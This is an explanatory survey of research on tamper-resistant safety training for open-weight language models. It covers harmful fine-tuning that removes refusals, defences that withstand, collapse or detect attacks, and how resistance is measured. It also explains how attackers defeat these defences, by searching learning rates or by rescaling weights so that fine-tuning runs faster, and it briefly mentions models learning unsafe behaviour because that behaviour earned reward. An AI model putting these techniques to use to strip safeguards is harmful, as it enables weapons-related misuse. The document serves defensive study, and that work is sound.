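# Tamper-resistant safety training for open-weight models: staying safe under attack, compared with collapsing or detecting the attacker

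## Open-weight models and harmful fine-tuning

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include the large language models Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and gpt-oss from OpenAI. Before release, developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy can then train it further on harmful examples, which is called harmful fine-tuning, and a short run is often enough to undo the safety training. Harmful fine-tuning is the main kind of tampering, which means any change an attacker makes to a released model's weights or internal workings. Tamper-resistant safety training tries to build safeguards that survive tampering. Some methods aim to keep the model safe throughout the attack, while others make it lose its general ability when attacked, or test whether an attack is under way.

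The benefits of open release depend on the same freedom to modify weights that makes harmful fine-tuning possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions research by groups that could not afford to train a large model, adaptation to under-resourced minority languages, and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own machine. A defence that stopped all fine-tuning would therefore remove much of the reason for publishing the weights. Open models are also getting stronger. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (August 2026), the British AI Security Institute found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously.

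### What happens in fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities, and training means adjusting the weights.

The loss is a single number for how badly the model does on a set of examples. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: it shows whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. In its simplest form, a training step moves every weight a little way downhill:

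θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The learning rate η sets how far each step goes. A rate that is too high can wreck the model, and one that is too low hardly changes it, so people who fine-tune models, including attackers, tend to try several.

Developers first run this procedure in pretraining, on trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure afterwards to a much smaller dataset, to give the model a particular skill or manner. A hospital teaching a model to write medical notes and someone teaching it to answer questions about nerve agents can use the same update rule with different training examples.

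LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have an inner width of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves enough memory for people with modest hardware to fine-tune fairly large models.

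### Refusing and not knowing

A pretrained model only continues text. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how developers usually train it further. They fine-tune it on sample instructions and good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgements of answers into a reward, or direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The resulting model follows instructions and refuses requests that break the developer's safety policy.

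A developer may want a model to refuse harmful requests, to lack dangerous knowledge altogether, or both. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) treat these as separate problems. They test refusal by checking whether the model gives harmful answers to harmful requests, and knowledge by checking whether it fails questions on a hazardous subject while still doing well on everything else. An attacker who stripped out every refusal might still get the recipe for a toxin from a model that had only learned to refuse, but would get little from a model that lacked the knowledge.

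Ensuring that a model lacks particular knowledge is much harder after pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training. Researchers have developed many "unlearning" methods for this purpose. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that many of them only make certain outputs less likely, which does not guarantee that the model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that was only suppressed, a process known as relearning.

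The alternative is to keep hazardous text out of the pretraining data. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that a model trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps and more than 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes material on an entire scientific or engineering domain, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They also note that one implementation of filtering, tried on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Developers therefore still have to train models to refuse, and further training could undo that.

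### What the developer gives up at release

A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can add safeguards beyond the model's training. It can screen prompts and answers with separate classifiers, watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and ban accounts. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can avoid them. They can leave off any filter that ships with the model, and the developer does not receive their prompts or have an account to ban.

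Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual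 abuse material.

The same problem rules out many defences against harmful fine-tuning. Some add safety data while a customer fine-tunes the model, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *TamperBench* that these defences require control over the fine-tuning, which a company has when it sells fine-tuning as a service but not when it publishes the weights. An open-weight model's protection has to be in the weights when they are released.

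### How little it takes to undo refusal

In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could break the safety training of Llama and of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Common harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a user could damage them without meaning to. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites five papers from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training.

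So little fine-tuning is enough because harmful fine-tuning often removes refusal without teaching anything new. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, note that pretrained models already contain substantial harmful knowledge in many domains. The way loss is distributed across a training example suggests why removing refusal can be so fast. Suppose the example pairs a dangerous request with a helpful answer. Safety training has made the model likely to open with an apology, so the first words of the helpful answer have a low probability and a high loss, and much of the early correction falls there. Once the model begins to comply, it can draw on pretraining to continue the answer. An attacker who wants a skill the model never acquired needs more time and data, as the Oxford result indicates.

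After three years of newer models, open-weight models are still vulnerable to tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 of them, with up to about 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had extra defences. The researchers tried 40 settings for each model and attack, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller follow-up, size gave no protection. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. Harmless fine-tuning also did damage, but much less. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.35 after harmless runs and 0.85 after malicious ones. These figures concern refusal, and the study did not test models that rely on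 a lack of harmful knowledge for their safety.

### The order of moves

Tamirisa and colleagues describe tampering with open-weight models as a game in which the developer moves once, before release, and the attacker moves afterwards with access to the finished weights. The developer publishes weights θ_G that carry a safeguard G, and wants them to score high on both safety and capability. The attacker modifies θ_G into θ_G′ to lower the safety score. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. The game includes a capability measure because the developer could otherwise win by overwriting the weights with noise.

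The attacker has a large advantage because they act after the developer. They can read the published description of a defence and choose a method to suit it. If fine-tuning fails at one learning rate, they can start again from the original weights, having lost only time and computation. The developer cannot respond after release and can only test attacks beforehand. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes one such test. Before publishing gpt-oss, the company fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the result still fell short of its closed model o3. Such a test can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it covers only the attacks that the developer thought of and paid for, while the weights stay in circulation as attack methods improve.

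Most work on the subject assumes an attacker who has full access to the weights but less compute than it would take to train a comparable model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that someone who could pay for a large fraction of pretraining could build a model without safeguards instead of attacking this one. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. That is tiny compared with pretraining, so a defence that holds for 500 steps may still fail well within the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make the attack onerous. Threat models also differ in the kinds of attack they allow. Tamirisa and colleagues consider only fine-tuning, while Hossain and colleagues also let the attacker interfere with the model's internal representations while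 it runs.

### The measures

Experiments in this field report their results on a small set of tests.

| Measure | What it contains | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity | Accuracy; guessing gives 25%, and a defender who wants the knowledge gone aims for about that |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 general subjects | Accuracy; guessing gives 25%, and a high score means general ability is intact |
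| BeaverTails | Harmful prompts with responses, for carrying out attacks and for testing their effect | Usually as an attack success rate |
| StrongREJECT | A grading of each answer for compliance, specificity and convincingness | From 0 to 1; higher is more harmful |
| Attack success rate | The share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer | From 0% to 100%; higher is worse for the defender |

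The WMDP benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. Its questions cover expert knowledge that surrounds the hazardous material but leave out the material itself, on the assumption that a model without the first will also lack the second. For attack success rates, researchers mostly use another model to decide which answers are harmful. Kuo and colleagues, for instance, give each prompt and answer to a judge model with 13 billion parameters, which returns a yes or a no. This can count a vague answer the same as a detailed one, and the StrongREJECT scale is meant to capture the difference.

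Evaluations of harmfulness should also measure capability. Hossain and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they lifted their 10% limit on capability loss, the fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers might have been of little practical use to an attacker.

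## What it means for a model to stay safe under attack

Most safety tests measure how a model behaves as released, but an attacker may change that behavior greatly with a few dozen training steps. Tests of tamper resistance therefore measure the model's behavior after an attacker has modified it. Developers seldom publish such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

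### The definition

Tamirisa and colleagues define a model as staying safe under attack if the attacked weights θ_G′ still score high for safety across a broad range of strong attacks and the released weights θ_G score high for capability. The safety metric depends on the kind of safeguard. For safeguards against hazardous knowledge, it is the tampered model's error rate on WMDP questions. For refusal safeguards, it is the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a refusal) that fail against the tampered model.

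Under this definition, training the model towards harm must fail or be too slow to be worthwhile. The model doesn't have to detect the attack, so no part of it has to distinguish a hospital's medical notes from instructions for a nerve agent. This means an attacker has no detector to disable, and harmless training can't be mistaken for an attack. But the defence also can't respond more strongly when an attack is stronger than the developer expected.

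The phrase "a broad range of strong attacks" leaves much of the choice of attacks to the tester. Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 26, which differed in learning rate, schedule, optimiser, batch size and data. They added some after finding that these attacks broke earlier versions of the defence. Their headline comparison averages the results, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. If nine attacks out of ten leave the safety score at 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.1, the average is 0.82, but an attacker who finds the successful attack has a model that scores 0.1. Hossain and colleagues report the worst case as well as the average, and treat the average as a sign of how long an attacker might have to search.

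The kinds of attack matter as much as their number. Casper and colleagues count steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs), model editing, and pruning (deleting some of the weights) as tampering, but note that research has concentrated on fine-tuning. A model might meet the definition for fine-tuning but not for pruning.

### Four conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) breaks the requirement into four conditions: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability. A defence must meet the first three, while trainability is optional.

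A defended model is resistant if its harmfulness score stays at or below a limit, φ, while an attacker trains it on harmful data. The defender chooses both the measure of harmfulness and φ, which could be the score the safety-trained model had before any attack. Resistance is strong if the score stays within the limit however long the attacker trains, and weak if it does so for more steps than the attacker's budget allows. A laxer rule would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one, but the paper does not regard that as a real defence. The resistance condition applies whether the attacker wants to remove the model's refusals or teach it a new harmful skill.

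Stability means that, before any attack, the defended model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original and is no easier to jailbreak. Fine-tuning takes some technical skill, so a defence that hindered it but made jailbreaking easier would leave the model more open to misuse by people without that skill.

A defence built with one set of harmful examples has to generalise to others, because the defender will never see the attacker's dataset. In the easier case, the defender and the attacker use different examples from the same domain, such as different passages of toxic text. In the harder case, the domains differ, so a defence built on toxic text has to resist training on answers to dangerous questions, for example. A tester can approximate the harder case by leaving one category of BeaverTails, such as animal abuse, out of the defence and then attacking with it.

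Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the defended model on harmless tasks, reaching about the same performance as with the original in about the same number of steps. The test has to use a task the model initially does badly, or there would be no improvement to measure. Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. The paper recommends it anyway, partly because fine-tuning has commercial and scientific value and partly because people with harmless purposes would otherwise have a strong reason to undo the defence. If they succeeded and published their method, an attacker could use it too.

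A small demonstration in the same paper shows that a model can meet some of these conditions and fail another. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to refuse harmful requests while raising its loss on harmful answers. They then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 300 harmful examples, and GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 other questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. They set φ at 1.22, the original model's score before any attack. After 75 steps of harmful training, the defended model still scored 1.22. The defence also preserved its performance on ordinary text, but the model failed the test of trainability.

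The sample answers show that the harmfulness score stayed below the threshold because the model had lost the ability to write sentences. Before the attack, it refused to explain how to clog someone's toilet. After 50 steps it answered the same question with a string of unconnected words, and after 75 steps it was no better. The paper calls this a "self-destructing defence" and adds that the experiment was too weak to establish either strong or weak resistance. Even so, the result shows that a low harmfulness score can come either from a model that refuses or from one that no longer works.

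### Withstanding, collapsing and detecting

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) use that difference to classify defences. They observe that a useful attack has to produce a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. Withstanding defences, which they call "anchoring", try to stop the model from becoming harmful. Collapse defences, which they call "self-destruction", try to make the model lose its general ability if it does become harmful. They place twelve of the fifteen methods they review in the first group and three in the second. Their classification leaves out a third kind, detection defences, which test whether an attack is under way and act on the result.

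| Response | What must be true after the attack | What sets the defence off | What the attacker must overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstand | The model is still not harmful | Nothing; the protection is a standing property of the weights | Training towards harm that is slow or gets nowhere |
| Collapse | The model may be willing to help with harm but is no longer able to | Harmful training, which damages general ability as it goes along | The link between learning harm and losing ability |
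| Detect | Whatever the response was meant to achieve, such as leaving the model unchanged | A measurement that crosses a threshold | The test, by fooling it or removing it |

Withstanding and collapse defences also differ in their effect on the loss. During harmful fine-tuning, the attacker tries to lower the model's loss on harmful answers. A withstanding defence is meant to keep that loss high, while a collapse defence can let it fall, provided that the loss on ordinary tasks rises at the same time.

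Defenders can pursue either aim with much the same mathematics. Several methods run a simulated attack during safety training, and Zloczower and colleagues write their objective as

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ is the current set of weights and θ′ is what the simulated attack turns it into. L_align is the usual loss for keeping a model safe and useful, R is a penalty on the result of the simulated attack, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. If R penalises a θ′ that has become harmful, the defence is meant to withstand the attack. If R penalises a θ′ that still works well on harmless tasks, the defence is meant to make the model collapse. TAR, the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed, is an example of the former, and the method in *CTRAP* (2025) is an example of the latter.

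A defence can also combine the two aims. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, which is designed to keep a model's harmfulness low under mild attacks and make the model collapse under severe ones. The labels describe the designer's intent, and a defence may behave differently in a test.

### Three hard cases

A developer who overwrote the weights with noise would produce a model that meets the resistance and generalisation conditions but fails the stability condition. Random weights also mark the upper limit of what any defence can achieve, because an attacker can always discard the released weights and train a harmful model from scratch.

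A defence can also leave the released model intact but make all further training fail. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with spectral deformation, which rescales parts of the model so that its outputs barely change but ordinary training steps become destructive. At a high enough setting, every fine-tuning run in the paper's main test of hazardous knowledge ruined the model, usually within about ten steps. Against those runs, the defence met the conditions of resistance, stability and generalisation.

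Spectral deformation qualifies as a defence under the four conditions because trainability is optional. But it affects training on any data in the same way, so fine-tuning on the hospital's medical notes would ruin the model just as fine-tuning on instructions for a nerve agent would. Without ordinary fine-tuning, there would be much less reason to publish the weights, which is a good argument for treating trainability as a requirement in practice.

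The last case is a fixed gate inside the model. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) inserts layers that block the training signal from some examples and let the rest through. The gate computes a number from the model's internal representation of each example and compares it with a threshold that the developer set using harmful data. Huang and colleagues say that this is not "a hard semantic decision" about whether an example is harmful, and the gate does not interpret the text. But it is still a detection defence, because it measures each example and treats it differently according to the result, and can therefore block a harmless example or miss a harmful one. It shares the goal of a withstanding defence, which is a model that is no more harmful after the attack than before.

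The gate also relies on restricting the attacker's access, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues give their attacker unrestricted access to the weights. Huang and colleagues assume that the developer can protect the gate after release, for example through encryption, and they exclude attacks that delete, bypass or replace it. Their defence is for partly open models, because someone who could edit every part of the model could remove the gate before training.

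### Does collapse count as success?

Tamirisa and colleagues measure capability on θ_G, the model before the attack, and so does the stability condition. Neither specifies how capable the model should be after the attack, and researchers have answered that question in opposite ways.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, require general ability to survive. They call a model tamper-resistant if recovering the hazardous knowledge takes extensive fine-tuning and general capabilities "degrade minimally" along the way. At regular intervals during an attack they calculate

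score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

and add up the results over the whole run. Safety here is the error rate on the biology questions in WMDP, and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Suppose that a model which withstands an attack has a safety score of 0.75 and a capability score of 0.6. It gets 0.45. A collapsed model with the same safety but a capability of 0.25 gets about 0.19. A model that has relearned the hazardous material and kept its abilities, with scores of 0.35 and 0.6, gets 0.21. On this measure, a collapse that leaves the attacker with nothing useful can look slightly worse than a successful attack.

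The choice made a large difference to TAR. Across the attacks in TamperTest, a Llama 3 model defended with TAR averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. It came last of eleven models, below an undefended Llama of the same size. Zloczower and colleagues classify TAR as an anchoring defence, but in this test it behaved like a collapse defence. If the only goal were to keep hazardous knowledge from the attacker, the same result could count as a success.

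Rosati, Zeng and colleagues take that view in their work on spectral deformation, stating that "model collapse counts as successful". They treat a model as collapsed once its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit on capability loss has a similar effect, although they add that some successful attacks may not have to meet it.

A model's measured resistance can depend on whether an attack that destroys its usefulness counts as a success. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines resistance as the number of training steps the fastest attack in a given family needs to bring the harmful loss down to a set level. If no attack reaches that level, resistance is infinite. The definition can also require a successful attack to keep the model's usefulness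 within a set tolerance. If a model learns the harmful answers in 50 steps but always collapses as it does so, its resistance is 50 steps without this requirement and infinite with it.

When judging misuse, it seems right to count collapse as a failed attack, because a person who wants help with a weapon gains little from a model that writes nonsense. This protection is limited, though, since the attacker can start again from the original download. Collapse is also a poor result for people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, perhaps because some harmful examples slipped into an otherwise ordinary dataset, and who need a model that still works after training. A model that stays safe and still works after the attack serves these people as well as frustrating the attacker, so it meets a higher standard. To show which result a defence has achieved, evaluators have to report harmfulness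 and ability separately throughout the attack.

### The name "self-destructing models"

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues cite *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) for their rule about collapse. That paper defines a self-destructing model mainly by the resources needed to adapt it to a harmful task, although the title suggests a model that wrecks itself when someone misuses it. Harmful adaptation should take so many resources that an attacker "would rather start from scratch", while the model remains useful for its intended tasks.

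They distinguish two kinds of cost, the data that an attacker needs and the computation. For data, they compare the released model with one whose weights are random:

advantage = best harmful-task score from the released model − best harmful-task score from a random model

The attacker trains the released model and a randomly initialized one on the same number of examples, searching for the best settings for each. The released model ordinarily has a large advantage because pretraining lets it learn from a few examples. Henderson and colleagues want a self-destructing model whose advantage is zero or less on the harmful task, but which remains as useful as ever for other tasks.

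This measure covers only the harmful task, so a model that collapsed during the attack would score well. That may be why later researchers cite the paper to support counting collapse as success. But the method doesn't train the model to collapse, so Zloczower and colleagues list it under anchoring. Henderson and colleagues mention hidden triggers for self-destruction only as an idea for future work. Wang and colleagues credit them with the concept of a self-destructive model, but say their own method, SEAM, goes beyond "simply increasing the cost" of harmful fine-tuning by making the model's performance break down.

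*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* avoids the term for similar reasons. It uses "immunization" instead because defenders may want the model to remain trainable for harmless purposes, and may need it to keep working after harmful training.

### Are these defences passive?

Withstanding defences could be described as passive, since they need no monitoring or action by the developer after release. Engineers use the word in a similar way for a reactor whose emergency cooling relies on gravity instead of pumps. The analogy is limited because an attacker who fine-tunes a model changes the weights that hold its protection, while a reactor operator cannot switch off gravity by mistake.

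Zloczower and colleagues make this their main objection to treating such defences as lasting. They argue that all fifteen methods they reviewed, including collapse defences, rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some methods protect against small changes to the weights or to internal activity. Others scramble the harmful representations that exist at release, train against a short simulated attack, or link harmful learning to lost ability. Once the weights are public, nothing holds an attacker to these assumptions. Each training step moves the model a little further from the one the developer prepared, and enough steps can take it outside the region where the protection works. When they tested six of the methods against long attacks, the model ended up more harmful than at release in all 72 runs, though in some cases only slightly.

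Testing a model only against fine-tuning can also miss whole types of attack. Kuo and colleagues obtained harmful answers from models defended with TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning them.

Some designs would enforce protection after release. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests that cryptographic methods might provide strong resistance by preventing unauthorised changes to the weights. The protected gate in *Gradient Immunity* uses a similar idea. But these designs work by withholding some control over the model, which makes it less open.

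Attackers have limits too, however, so a defence built on a limited picture can still stop someone who cannot afford to train past it.

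## Measuring resistance by what an attack costs

People attack a released model because doing so is cheaper than training their own. Henderson and colleagues measure that saving as the released model's advantage over a model with random weights. The advantage can be better results from the same data or the same results from less computation. A perfect defence would eliminate it on the harmful task.

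### The head start from pretraining

Suppose an attacker has n harmful examples and cannot easily get more. The head start is then

E_data(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

θ is the released model's weights, θᵣ is random weights for the same kind of model, and Dₙ is the set of n examples. The function f is one way of adapting a model, such as fine-tuning at a certain learning rate and batch size, and M is the adapted model's score on the harmful task. Each maximum is over F, the set of methods and settings the attacker can try. A bigger F represents an attacker with more resources, since someone who can try 50 runs is more likely to find a good setting than someone who can try only one. If the best attack on the released model scored 85% with 50 examples, and the best attempt from random weights scored 60%, the head start would be 25 percentage points. Henderson and colleagues average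 this over several dataset sizes.

When data is plentiful, even a model with random weights may learn the task eventually, and pretraining mainly saves computation:

E_compute(p) = C(F, θᵣ, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the amount of work it takes to search through F until some model reaches performance p. It could be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, hours or the number of settings tried. If reaching p took 100,000 hours of computing from random weights and two hours from the released ones, the head start would be 99,998 hours. A defence that made the attack take ten times as long would only reduce the head start to 99,980 hours.

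The researchers tested the data formula on a very small language model and left computation for future work. The model's useful task was to identify a person's profession from a professional biography, and the harmful task was to identify the person's gender. With the original biographies, a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from 10 examples, so a trained model had almost no head start for a defence to remove. They therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their". They gave each simulated attacker 50 fine-tuning runs and let it choose the best settings using far more evaluation data than a real attacker would probably have. At every dataset size, the defended model learned to identify gender about as well as a model that started from random weights.

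For a large language model, the same standard is extremely hard to meet. An 8-billion-parameter model with random weights would probably still be guessing after fine-tuning on a thousand biology questions, so a perfectly defended model would also have to be guessing after the same fine-tuning. The standard is even harder to meet when measured in computation, because pretraining uses trillions of tokens while a fine-tuning attack may need only a few hundred examples. Most later work drops the comparison with random weights and counts the training steps an attack needs.

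### Hitting time

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* compares those steps with the attacker's budget. If h(θₜ) is the harmfulness score after t steps and φ is the highest score the defender accepts, strong resistance means h(θₜ) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance requires this only up to T, the number of steps the attacker's budget allows. The paper assumes that the attacker has enough harmful data. It relies on policies governing access to computing power to deal with anyone who could afford to train a model from scratch.

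Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define the crossing point formally and call it the hitting time. For an attack A on released weights θ,

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

L is the loss on the harmful data, and ε is the level at which the attack counts as successful. A specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser and step size, and how the attacker samples the examples. E is the average over the random parts of the attack, such as the order of the examples.

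Strong resistance corresponds to an infinite hitting time, where the loss never falls to ε, and weak resistance corresponds to a hitting time longer than T. The correspondence is loose because resistance is defined by a harmfulness score and hitting time by a loss. The average also makes the defense look slightly stronger than it is, because an attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result rather than a typical one.

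### Why the cost is a minimum

The attacker chooses A after seeing the model, so the developer cannot count on a slow one. Resistance to a whole family of attacks is therefore the lowest hitting time in the family:

τ(θ; family) = min τ(θ; A) over every A in the family

This makes resistance easy to overstate. If an attack succeeds in 66 steps, the model's resistance is at most 66 steps, but a failed attack doesn't establish a minimum, because another setting might have worked. Cryptographers face a similar problem when they rate a cipher by the work that the best known attack requires, and they have to lower the rating when someone finds a better attack.

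Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible attack would take a prohibitive amount of computation, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps, algorithm and data. Researchers do not yet know which combinations a good test needs and which are redundant. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends at least varying the learning rate, from one too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin it.

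### How the learning rate changes the result

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues show how much this matters in their work on spectral deformation. They fine-tuned models on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tested them on 255 others. Each attack ran for up to 510 steps of six questions each, or three passes through the data. They stopped a run early if the model passed 60% accuracy or its perplexity doubled, and they repeated each attack three times. The results for TAR and an undefended Llama model were as follows.

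| Learning rate | Undefended Llama: steps to pass 60% | TAR: steps to pass 60% | TAR's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached; 31% after 510 steps | More than 5 times |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 | 4.2 times |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 | 3.8 times |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 | 3.3 times |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 | 6.6 times |

At the lowest rate, 510 steps of fine-tuning raised TAR's accuracy only from 29% to 31%. At ten times that rate, its accuracy passed 60% in about 66 steps. Someone who tested only the lowest rate might therefore wrongly conclude that fine-tuning hardly works on TAR. The same problem was common among the nine defences that the researchers tested by this method and that other groups had applied after pretraining. Seven of them stayed below 60% for the whole attack at the lowest rate, but none lasted longer than about 70 steps at the tenfold rate.

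An attacker would use the fastest rate for each model. At those rates, the attack took about 10 steps on the undefended Llama and 66 on TAR, so over the rates tested TAR made the attack about 6.6 times as long. This was the best result of the nine by this measure. The attacker needed to show the model about 400 questions instead of 60.

The ratio is approximate. The step counts look like averages of multiples of ten, which suggests that the researchers checked accuracy every ten steps. The undefended model may have passed 60% before its first check, in which case TAR's true gain is larger. Some of the defended models also came from Llama 3 and others from Llama 3.1. The TAR model started further from 60%, at 29% compared with 48% for the undefended model. But this explains only part of the difference, because a model treated with the unlearning method ELM started at 20% and passed 60% in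 about 20 steps at its fastest rate.

TAR's gain was much smaller when the attacker wanted to remove refusals. The same researchers fine-tuned models on BeaverTails until a classifier judged more than 60% of their answers harmful. At the fastest rate, this took about 40 steps for the undefended model and 46 for TAR. A measure of resistance therefore applies to one kind of harm, and TAR's figure of 6.6 is weak evidence of how long its refusals would last.

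The minimum can also fall later, when someone thinks of a new kind of attack. RepNoise, another defence, trains a model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text. At the lowest learning rate, under 10% of the model's answers were harmful after 2,597 steps of fine-tuning on BeaverTails. At the highest rate, the share of harmful answers passed 60% in 63 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then applied spectral deformation to the model at a mild setting, too weak to make training fail. The rescaling made the gradients larger, and the share of harmful answers passed 60% in about 23 steps at the lowest rate. Spectral deformation was designed to slow attacks, but anyone with the weights could apply it this way before training to speed one up.

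### The problem of comparing different models

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also attacked a model from the Deep Ignorance project, which produced the Oxford result on filtered pretraining data. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 48% after 510 steps. At 0.00003, it took about 126 steps to pass 60%, nearly twice as many as TAR and more than twelve times as many as the undefended Llama.

Those ratios do not show what filtering achieved, because the filtered model was not built from Llama. It has 6.9 billion parameters and its own pretraining data, and it started at 41%. The same learning rate can also affect models differently, and the unfiltered version of this model learned effectively only at rates of 0.00001 and above. A fair test would attack the filtered and unfiltered versions side by side, but this comparison did not include the unfiltered one.

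Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ran that test by training both versions on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the filtered one took 150, only 1.2 times as many.

They then removed even that gain by rescaling the weights. A language model's attention layers determine how much each earlier word matters by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying the weights that produce the queries by 8 and dividing those that produce the keys by 8 leaves every product, and so the model's output, unchanged. But it changes the gradients, so the same training step alters the model differently. After this rescaling, the filtered model also took 125 steps. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction slowed it to 225 steps, which made it look more resistant than the filtered one. The rescaling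 takes one pass through the query and key weights and no training.

The researchers conclude that the filtered model's reported resistance is an artefact of how its weights are scaled. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three short runs of each attack. On questions that the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model scored 54% at the end and the unfiltered one 60%, so a small difference may remain. The Oxford team's attack was also much longer than these runs. But the experiment shows that the number of steps an attack needs depends partly on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary and which an attacker can change with almost no effort.

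### Accidents and attackers

How much it helps to make safeguards harder to remove depends on who might remove them. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to remove them, from a security regime, in which someone is.

The hospital that trains a model to write medical notes belongs to the safety regime. So does a company that uses reinforcement learning to improve a model and finds that it has learned unsafe behaviour because that behaviour earned a high reward. Making harmful training slower can prevent such accidents, and the researchers add that it may help developers show responsibility and avoid liability.

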